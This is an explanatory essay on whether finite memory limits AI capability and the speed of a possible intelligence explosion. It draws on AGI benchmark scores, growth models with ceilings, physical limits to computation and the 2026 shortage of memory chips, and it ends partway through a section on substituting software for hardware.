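The evidence suggests that a shortage of bits is not what holds AI models back. If it were, factual knowledge should be one of their weakest areas, but it was the strongest for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scored AI models on ten abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence, with up to ten points for each. GPT-4 received 27 points out of 100, including 8 for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing, and 4 for mathematics. It received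 none for reasoning, vision, hearing or storing new long-term memories.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so we cannot directly compare its storage capacity with a brain's. But we would expect a different pattern of scores if its main problem were too little memory. Newer models reason much better than GPT-4, partly because they write long chains of intermediate steps, which need no extra parameters.

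### Context windows

A model's context window limits how much the model can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 62 hours of speech at 200 words a minute. People remember things from years ago, so a model that relied only on its window would be at a serious disadvantage.

The text in a million-token context window takes up only about 2 megabytes. But as a transformer processes the text, it stores a list of numbers for every token in every layer, which attention uses when processing later tokens. If a model has 100 layers and stores 2,000 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number, it needs 400 kilobytes for each token and 400 gigabytes for the full window, about 200,000 times the size of the text.

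Long windows therefore need a lot of memory, and here a shortage of space is a real problem. But the shortage is caused by the form in which the model stores the text. Someone who listened to continuous speech for 16 hours a day over 80 years would hear about 5.6 billion words, and a plain transcript would take up only 34 gigabytes. A model could keep the transcript on a disk and load the relevant parts into its window, if it could identify them.

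The window is also a weakness in only some comparisons with people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks down the scores from the same tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 100 per cent for holding text in working memory, but GPT-5 scored 25 per cent for images and zero for sound. The sound tests are short and people can pass them, so the zero is unlikely to be due to recordings taking up more space than transcripts.

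### Learning after training

In these tests, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts of long-term memory storage, which *A Definition of AGI* describes as the ability to continually learn new information. The parts test whether a model can remember associations, the meaning of what it has read, and exact wording. Both models now have successors, but the result follows from a design that many models share. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so nothing a user tells it changes them.

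A model with fixed parameters would score zero however many it had, so the zeros don't measure its capacity. Human patients also show that capacity is distinct from the ability to store new memories. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both hippocampi from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Molaison kept most of his older knowledge and could hold a conversation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, even though most of his brain's synapses were still there.

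At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a person learns about 42 million bits a year. A model could store new learning in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that engineers can train while leaving the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that one adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, 21 million parameters could hold a year of human learning, and 1.7 billion could hold 80 years without any forgetting. The 80-year adapter would add less than half a per cent to a model with 405 billion parameters.

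The same experiments show how hard it can be to write to that space. When the researchers gave some of the smaller models a large set of random sequences, 16,000 training steps were not enough for the adapter to store a measurable part of even one. A person, by contrast, can often remember a new neighbour's name after hearing it once or twice. The adapter did learn something about the data in general. For one model, the average number of bits needed to encode a random sequence it had never seen fell from 1,068 to about 840. The number began above 704 because the model assigned higher probabilities to meaningful text than to random tokens.

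New learning can also damage old memories even when there is room for both. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and calculates its output from two inputs, x and y, as ax + by. Both parameters start at 0.

1. We teach it that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Ordinary training changes both parameters equally, so it ends with a = 1 and b = 1.
2. We then teach it that (1, 0) should give 0. Only a affects this answer, so training reduces a to 0 and leaves b at 1.
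3. The model now gives 1 for the first pair of inputs, when the right answer is 2. It has partly forgotten what it learned first.

The model had enough memory, since a = 0 and b = 2 would give both correct answers. If we alternate between the two lessons, b rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually reaches 2. Large networks have the same problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with new ones helps both large networks and the small model, but it requires retraining on old material whenever there is something new to learn.

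How much a lack of long-term storage matters depends on what we want from the system. *A Definition of AGI* gives every ability the same weight in its score, so a model with no long-term storage can make up for it by doing well elsewhere. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses a geometric mean, in which a score near zero on one ability sharply lowers the total. These critics' approach is better for judging the claim that AI cannot replicate all of human cognition, because a single missing ability makes that claim true of a particular system, though not of every system that engineers could build.

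### External memory and retrieval

Reynolds says that current models rely on very large context windows or external retrieval "to fake persistence". In external retrieval, a program saves notes or documents outside the model and puts some of them back into the window when they seem useful. "Fake" is a little harsh, since people keep diaries and address books too, but he is right that this is a different ability from learning. Someone with Molaison's condition would have great difficulty living alone even with a notebook.

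An external memory can be as large as its owner can afford, so it rarely fails for lack of space. Suppose a user mentions that Ann loved the new place on Mill Street, and the program saves this. A month later, the user asks for a restaurant that Ann would like. A search for the word "restaurant" will not find the note. A search by meaning might find it, or might return thirty notes about other restaurants instead. The program could also have classified the remark as unimportant and never saved it.

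Notes work very well when it is clear what to save. They worked for Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku models because a summary only has to record the state of the search. It is harder to know what to save from a conversation, because nobody can be sure which details will matter next year.

Models also have trouble retrieving what is already in their parameters. On the retrieval tests, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 67 per cent for recalling what they knew fluently and zero for avoiding hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. Limited storage space may be part of the cause, since a model too small to hold every fact in Wikidata must have gaps, and a larger model would have fewer.

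But not knowing a fact is different from making one up. Someone who has never learned the capital of Burkina Faso can say so, and people lack far more such facts than GPT-4 did. To avoid hallucinating, a model has to detect when it lacks the relevant information, and adding more facts does not give it that ability.

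## Growth models of an intelligence explosion with a limit

Even if finite memory limits what AI systems can do, we would not know how far above present systems the limit is, or how quickly AI systems would approach it. Growth models show how much each unknown matters.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

A common model of AI systems improving AI systems is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly a gain in capability speeds up further gains. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it:

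- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. For r = 0.5, it takes about 41 per cent longer.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For r = 2, if the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months, the next six weeks, and so on. A becomes infinite after one year.

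When r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it has passed every finite level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. People who use the equation usually think it describes part of the growth well and then stops being accurate.

Ord explains how to derive r from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same computers can run. Doubling the researchers multiplies their output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder. Together, these effects give r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

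The simplest way to add a ceiling is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, growth is 99.9 per cent as fast as it would be without a ceiling. It is 90 per cent as fast when A is a tenth of K, half as fast when A is half of K, and zero at K itself. For most of the way up, growth is almost exactly exponential.

For example, a ceiling a million times the starting level leaves about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is about a million. They would take 6.6 years at four months each, or 20 months at one month each. The table gives the same calculation for other ceilings.

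| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | Doublings | Time at four months each | Time at one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 1 million | 20 | 6.6 years | 20 months |
| 1 billion | 30 | 10 years | 2.5 years |

These times ignore the slowdown near the ceiling. In the logistic model, a system would have reached only half of the ceiling by then. With four-month doublings, it would need another 2.2 years to reach 99 per cent.

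A thousandfold error in the estimated ceiling changes the number of doublings needed to reach it by only about ten. The range Turing reported for the brain's storage, from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, covers about 17 doublings. If a ceiling depended on the brain's storage, the time needed to reach it would be uncertain by five or six years, at four months per doubling.

A ceiling therefore rules out endless growth but not necessarily fast growth. Anyone who argues from finite memory that an explosion would be small has to show that the ceiling is close to the starting level, perhaps within a factor of ten.

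### Why infinite growth requires ever shorter rounds

The equation dA/dt = kA^r treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, researchers or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. In his August 2026 paper, Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

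Suppose that capability A starts at 1 and that each round adds A² to A. After each of the first five rounds, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each round takes six months, A grows more than three-millionfold in two and a half years. The continuous equation with r = 2 would have reached infinity by then, but here A is finite on any given date, because only finitely many rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount.

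Ord proves that A becomes infinite by some date only if two conditions hold. Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to infinity. If the nth round takes 1/2^n years, all the rounds together take one year, but if it takes 1/n years, their total length has no limit, even though the rounds keep getting shorter. The gains do not have to increase, since adding the same amount infinitely many times is enough.

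An example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, shows how demanding this is. AI systems design faster chips, run on them, and so design the next chips in half the time. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But after ten doublings the next one would have to take 17 hours, and after 20 it would have to take one minute, which is too short for any factory to build a new generation of chips.

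Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving how a model is trained might take months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the program that controls how it works on a task, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if nothing else about the system changes.

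A minimum generation time removes the asymptote but does not necessarily prevent very fast growth. Suppose that each round doubles capability, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 60 months. If no round can take less than one month, capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows about a millionfold in 20 rounds, which take about 64 months instead of 59.

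Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. After twelve months it would have multiplied by about 310, but it would never become infinite. Ord therefore warns that we cannot tell from a few months of rising growth rates whether growth is heading for a vertical asymptote.

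### Where growth might stop

Ord lists several possible ceilings:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not reliably predict a chaotic system.
2. **Resources.** The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
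4. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
5. **Training data.** The available data may lack the information a system needs to learn some skills.
6. **The starting system.** An AI may be unable to make the next improvement because of its own limitations.

Finite memory is mainly a resource and hardware limit. A chip shortage could stop growth at one level, while a better type of memory could allow a higher one. Ord warns that growth might stop well below the physical limits, and that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

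Training data could plausibly limit AI to near human level in some fields. Current models learn a great deal from what people have written, and much recent progress has come from training them on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord notes that performance may level off where no such check exists. A system might then far surpass people at mathematics and programming but barely improve at judging novels. Whether that stopped an intelligence explosion would depend on which skills AI research needs.

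Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth accelerates.
3. The generation time stops falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly in the third phase. But even a constant speed-up could have large effects. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

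### How the choice of measure changes the curve

All of these models need a number for capability, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In chess, for example, the difference between two players' Elo ratings determines the odds that one beats the other, and each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their odds against a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Ord says it is unclear whether their progress should be described as linear or exponential.

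Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot turn unlimited growth into growth with a ceiling, as some other changes of measure can. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of a chess program whose score I rises steadily towards 1, the score of perfect play. If we measure its ability by 1/(1 − I) instead, the same improvement goes to infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that moves from almost perfect to perfect play has not become infinitely more intelligent.

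A bounded score can also hide large improvements. Suppose one system gets 90 per cent of the steps in a task right and a better one gets 99.9 per cent right. Their scores differ by only about ten percentage points, but on a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, the first system succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while the second succeeds nine times out of ten.

An infinite score on a measure of AI ability does not imply unlimited intelligence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Ord explains that if this length became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

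Anyone who claims that AI has a ceiling near human level should therefore specify the ability they mean. Multiple-choice tests have an obvious ceiling, and people may already be close to it, but we can't infer from this how quickly a machine could design a better chip.

### How far away the physical limits are

Physicists know more about the limits on hardware than about other limits on AI growth. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum performance of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer limited only by the laws of physics. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) basic operations per second. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², its maximum would be about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

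Lloyd estimated memory capacity from the number of distinguishable states that much energy could have as light filling the litre. The result is about 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound because it describes a particular physical system instead of a limit on every possible one.

Nobody is likely to build this computer, because its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion and correcting its errors could require it to give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the sun. Lloyd therefore also considered a computer made of ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei per kilogram. If each nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and the computer used the forces between nuclei and electrons to compute, it could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

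Even one bit per nucleus would give almost seven billion times (about 33 doublings) the highest anatomical estimate for the storage in a human brain's synapses, 1.5 × 10^15 bits. The physical limit on memory is therefore far above the brain's capacity, although engineers may never get close to it. Reading so much memory would also be slow. Lloyd notes that a computer with only 10^23 bits would need thousands of years to read them one after another at 10^12 bits per second.

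The research organisation Forethought gives a more practical estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The paper measures progress by effective compute, which counts better software as additional computing power. If new software gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room for improvement | Doublings |
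|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 times | 40 |
| Chip technology of the current type | 200 times | 8 |
| Chip technology near the limit for ordinary computing | 10^6 times | 20 |
| Chip production, using solar power on Earth | 10^5 times | 17 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | 10^14 times | 47 |

The chip figures have a fairly clear basis. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must use to erase a bit. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for chips in 2025. For production, Forethought assumed that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

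The software figure is much less certain. Forethought assumed that a person's brain performs the equivalent of 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and that training a future model, GPT-6, would take 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, matching the brain would make training 100,000 times more efficient. Forethought multiplied this by a further 10^4 to 10^10 because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The result is between 10^9 and 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle.

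Forethought described this as a rough research note and had limited confidence in its methods. But its estimates would have to be too high by an enormous factor for the ceiling to be close to present systems. If software could improve only a millionfold instead of a trillionfold, it would still have about 20 doublings left.

### How a ceiling can slow growth early

In the logistic equation, growth stays near full speed until the ceiling is close, but in other models the ceiling can slow growth much earlier. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses such a model. The model starts when an AI company no longer needs human researchers and can replace each one with 30 AI systems that are just as able and think 30 times faster. Computing hardware then stays constant, and only the software improves.

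Forethought also uses the symbol r, but for the returns to software research rather than the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r. As with that exponent, progress accelerates when r is above 1. The estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The model represents the ceiling by reducing r by a fixed amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, each doubling lowers r by 0.04. After five doublings r has fallen to 1, and from then on progress slows. In the logistic model, growth would still be at almost full speed at that point. Forethought admits that its way of reducing r is very specific and might be too strict or too lenient.

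Forethought put the ceiling for software between a million and 10^16 times the starting level and ran the model many times with different assumptions. The model gave about a 60 per cent chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress in one year, measured at its recent pace, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. These results show that a model can include a ceiling, fixed hardware and diminishing returns and still predict rapid growth. They are weak evidence that such growth will happen, because many of the inputs are guesses. Forethought notes that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is just over three doublings.

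The model also does not include memory as a separate input. Better software might need more memory for each AI system, in which case a fixed number of chips could run fewer systems. The model therefore does not rule out the possibility that memory chips could slow progress.

### Walsh's limits and Yampolskiy's reply

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. One is that intelligence must have limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light, and others may arise from complexity. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups, which researchers inferred from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates.

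This does not show that the limit is near human level, and Walsh sees no reason to suppose either that it is or that it is far above us. He predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubts only that its growth would run away.

Roman Yampolskiy, who later recommended restricting the storage of AI systems, had made many of the same arguments. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he accepts that limits exist but says they may be so far away that AI never reaches them in practice. An observer would then see the same explosion as if there were no limits. The calculations of Lloyd and Forethought support him on hardware, but they don't show whether some less obvious limit is closer.

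They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system could improve forever without more than doubling its intelligence. For example, gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking gains, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, add up to infinity.

The mathematics is correct, but this series grows so slowly that its sum passes 20 only after about 272 million terms. At one round a month, a system improving this way would need more than 22 million years to become 20 times as capable. Yampolskiy's example therefore refutes the claim that diminishing returns always create a ceiling, but it does not describe an explosion unless the rounds also become much shorter.

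Walsh also argues that faster computers help little with some problems. If adding one item to a problem doubles the time needed to solve it, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more items. This limit applies to people too, and more severely because they are slower. Yampolskiy adds that a machine does not have to solve unsolvable problems to be more intelligent than people.

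Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. He noted in 2016 that people had made all the improvements to deep learning algorithms, but that is no longer quite true. Ord gives examples of AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and helped write code for new AI systems. He describes these as minor cases of partial automation, so they do not show that AI can sustain its own improvement without people.

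Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction about memory. Buying more memory of the same type may make a system perform better, but to get better at improving itself, the system would have to design a better type of memory or better software. A system that ran out of space could therefore no longer grow by adding memory, but it could still improve its memory design or software.

### Hutter on bounded intelligence

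Hutter uses a definition of intelligence that has a maximum. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score lies between 0 and 1, and an ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could approach its score but never reach it.

This is a good argument that intelligence could be bounded, but it doesn't show where people are on the scale. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary person can play perfectly, and no machine can do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but people were nowhere near it, and programs now easily beat the best players. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum in general, though he cannot rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny difference in score might decide which of two very capable agents wins a competition.

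Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with fixed computing resources, even if algorithms improve, whereas Forethought's model produces rapid growth under those conditions. Their different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Hutter suggests imagining a virtual world that begins with copies of human minds, while Forethought starts with AI systems that it thinks learn far less efficiently than people. Such systems have more room to improve on the same hardware.

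### Bringsjord and computational classes

The logician Selmer Bringsjord told Mind Matters (2022) that he considers the singularity mathematically impossible. He argues that machines of one class, such as finite-state machines, cannot build a machine of a more powerful class, such as Turing machines. If he is right and human minds are in a higher class than computers, computers could never build a machine with human-level intelligence.

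That would put the ceiling below human level, but only if human minds are in a higher class, and neither the mathematics nor the physics of noisy brains supports this. If people and computers belong to the same class, the argument does not limit AI to human performance. A pocket calculator's processor and a supercomputer are in the same class if each has as much storage as it needs, although the supercomputer is vastly more useful.

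Bringsjord's claim that a machine cannot build one of a more powerful class is also doubtful. A computer with an endless supply of disks is equivalent to a Turing machine, and a robot that was only a finite-state machine could install the disks. The computer's extra power comes from the supply of disks, not from the robot.

Bringsjord (2011) also used evidence from the technology of the time. He and his co-authors argued that belief in the singularity was closer to religion than to science, partly because a bright toddler was far better at language than any machine. Machines are now better at language than toddlers, so the comparison no longer supports their conclusion.

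Wiedermann (2012) argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in Σ₂, a class containing questions that an ordinary Turing machine cannot always answer. He also describes an infinite series of more powerful systems, some of them above the human level, so his bound applies to people and does not set a maximum for machines.

### Slower growth without a low ceiling

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does put the ceiling near human level, predicting that limits will take effect within about a factor of ten of our level of knowledge. Its main reason is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing down. It quotes a former head of Intel, who said in 2015 that doubling took closer to two and a half years than two.

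Improvement can continue even if doublings slow down. If each doubling took two and a half years instead of two, a thousandfold improvement would take 25 years instead of 20. There are physical limits to how small transistors can be, but they don't depend on how much people know, so it would be a coincidence if chips stopped improving just as AI reached human level.

Objections to fast growth are more convincing when they concern the rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions that lack adequate support, an objection that does not require a ceiling. Suppose that capability can increase a millionfold and that the first doubling takes four months. The whole increase then takes 6.6 years if r = 1, about 14 years if r = 0.9, and about 820 years if r = 0.5.

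## Memory chips and the speed of AI progress

A practical argument about memory, like Thorstad's objection, concerns the rate of growth. AI systems need fast memory chips, these chips are scarce, and new factories take years to build. Self-improvement might therefore be slow even if every theoretical limit is far away. This version of the argument from finite memory is the best supported, because AI companies cannot buy as much fast memory as they want.

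### Disks, working memory and high-bandwidth memory

Computers use several types of memory, and the cheap types are slow. Disk storage keeps data when the power is off. It includes hard drives and solid-state drives, which use chips called flash. Working memory uses faster chips called DRAM, which lose their contents without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor, with far more connections to it than ordinary working memory has.

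The table gives the typical speed of each type of memory and the time it would take to read 49 gigabytes, the size of a model with 24.5 billion parameters at two bytes each.

| Type of memory | Gigabytes per second | Time to read 49 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | 0.25 | 3 minutes |
| Solid-state drive | 10 | 5 seconds |
| DRAM in a server | 500 | 0.1 seconds |
| HBM beside one AI processor | 3,350 | 0.015 seconds |

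Any of these could hold the model, but a language model has to read its parameters again for every token it writes. If it read them from a solid-state drive, it would produce one token every five seconds.

### How bandwidth limits a language model

The speed in the last row, 3.35 terabytes per second, is that of Nvidia's H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM. If the model reads 49 gigabytes for each token, the most it can produce for one user is

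3,350 / 49 ≈ 68 tokens per second.

That is about 50 words a second, much faster than anyone speaks. But a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first would take almost five minutes to begin its answer.

Each token takes about 49 billion arithmetic operations, two per parameter. An H100 can do those in about a twentieth of a millisecond, but reading the parameters from memory takes 15 milliseconds, so the processor is idle nearly all of the time.

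Operators reduce this waste by batching, or serving several users at once. The processor reads each parameter once and uses it to calculate a token for every user. It also has to read the numbers stored about each user's text. At 400 kilobytes per token, as in the earlier example of a context window, 5,000 tokens take up 2 gigabytes. Fifteen such users need 30 gigabytes, which together with the parameters almost fills the HBM. Each step now reads 79 gigabytes, so each user gets 42 tokens per second instead of 68, but total output is nine times higher.

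Engineers can also compress the parameters by rounding each one from 16 bits to 4, which reduces their total size to 12.25 gigabytes. The operator can then give one user faster answers or serve more users at once.

| Arrangement | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 16-bit parameters | 49 | 68 | 68 |
| 15 users, 16-bit parameters | 79 | 42 | 636 |
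| One user, 4-bit parameters | 12.25 | 273 | 273 |
| 33 users, 4-bit parameters | 78.25 | 43 | 1,413 |

The last arrangement gets about 21 times as many tokens as the first from the same chip, although rounding can make a model less accurate. An operator can also divide the parameters among eight processors, so that each reads an eighth of them. Ignoring communication time between processors, that would raise the limit for one user from 68 to about 550 tokens per second, but it requires eight times as much HBM.

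A shortage of HBM restricts both total throughput and the speed for each user. If AI systems did AI research, total throughput would determine how many could work at once, and the speed for each user would determine how fast each one could run, which would affect the generation time.

### Shortages, prices and new factories

SK Hynix, the world's second-largest maker of memory chips, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The company attributes the shortage to the difficulty of the most advanced manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build factories (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Its operating margin was 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which gives it a strong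 incentive to produce more if it can.

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories and the same wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March 2026 that the supply of wafers was more than 20 per cent below demand, and that securing more takes at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* gives dates for several of the new plants discussed below.

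| Company and site | Planned date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin (first phase) | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (HBM packaging and testing) | Completion at the end of 2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | In operation by 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | First output in 2028 |

TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* reports that the South Korean government also plans to double the country's memory chip capacity within five years, which is growth of about 15 per cent a year. The number of bits can grow faster than factory capacity, because newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected shipments of HBM, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027. At that rate they would double every 18 to 21 months. TrendForce expected demand to grow even faster, so there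 can be a shortage while output is still growing.

*삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that the average price of HBM will rise from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027. That would raise the cost of the memory in a 288-gigabyte processor from about $4,000 to about $8,800.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would take up 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. It expected their total spending to rise by 50 per cent in 2027, which implies that their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 per cent. This forecast may be too high, since TrendForce had lowered its estimates of 2027 memory revenue by November.

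### How long the shortage might last

金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce throughout 2027, but expects an oversupply of flash, which is used for storage, and a fall in flash prices from the second quarter. The shortage of storage space, which is what people usually mean when they say that digital memory is finite, is therefore likely to ease before the shortage of DRAM.

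TrendForce also disagrees with the manufacturers about DRAM. It expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, or to start falling in late 2027 if demand is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* gives the main reasons: high prices have reduced demand for consumer electronics, Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, and new factories should open by 2028. GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects the wholesale price of DRAM to halve in 2028, from $16 to $8 per gigabyte, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*

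The disagreement arises partly because, as Digitec's *Trendforce* points out, TrendForce's forecast is about prices for ordinary DRAM, while the manufacturers are talking about the whole market, including HBM. Manufacturers also benefit from emphasising scarcity when they negotiate prices. But Micron's chief executive said that supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with falling prices in early 2028.

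### Memory compared with processors and electricity

The best evidence that HBM is limiting the number of AI processors comes from Nvidia's plans for its Rubin Ultra processor. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) describes a report by the investment bank Cantor, whose analysts spoke to people in the memory industry at a trade show. The analysts said Nvidia preferred stacks of 8 memory chips to stacks of 12 because HBM was scarce and Nvidia wanted to keep shipping about 15 million processors. With 12 chips per stack, the same supply would be enough for only 10 million.

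This is second-hand, and the people who said it sell memory. But the plan itself seems real, since Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that both suppliers aim to start volume shipments of the smaller stacks in the second quarter of 2027.

Processors are scarce too. TSMC, which makes most advanced processors, cannot meet all its orders, and 권 reports that some of the work is going to Intel and Samsung. If memory and processor production are both close to their limits, making more of one would soon leave the other as the bottleneck.

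Electricity may matter more from 2028. Texas has about 27 per cent of the power capacity planned for US data centres, and in November 2026 it elected a governor who had promised to pause permits for new ones. 이 notes in *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담* that a governor acting alone cannot ban construction, and that projects already under way will probably continue.

A fall in memory prices could therefore mean either that factories had caught up with demand or that companies had stopped buying memory because they had nowhere to plug it in.

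### Whether software can replace hardware

The length of any delay depends on how well better software can make up for missing hardware. Suppose every doubling of AI capability needed twice as much HBM, and the supply doubled every 18 to 21 months. A millionfold improvement would then take about 30 to 34 years, compared with 6.6 years at four months per doubling. If software could provide the same doublings on existing chips, the shortage would cause little delay.

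Economists usually study this kind of question with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. For AI research, one version is

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is computing power and L is research labour, by people or AI systems. Both are 1 today. The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases, so with fixed computing power, progress can never be more than 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today.

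| σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | No limit |

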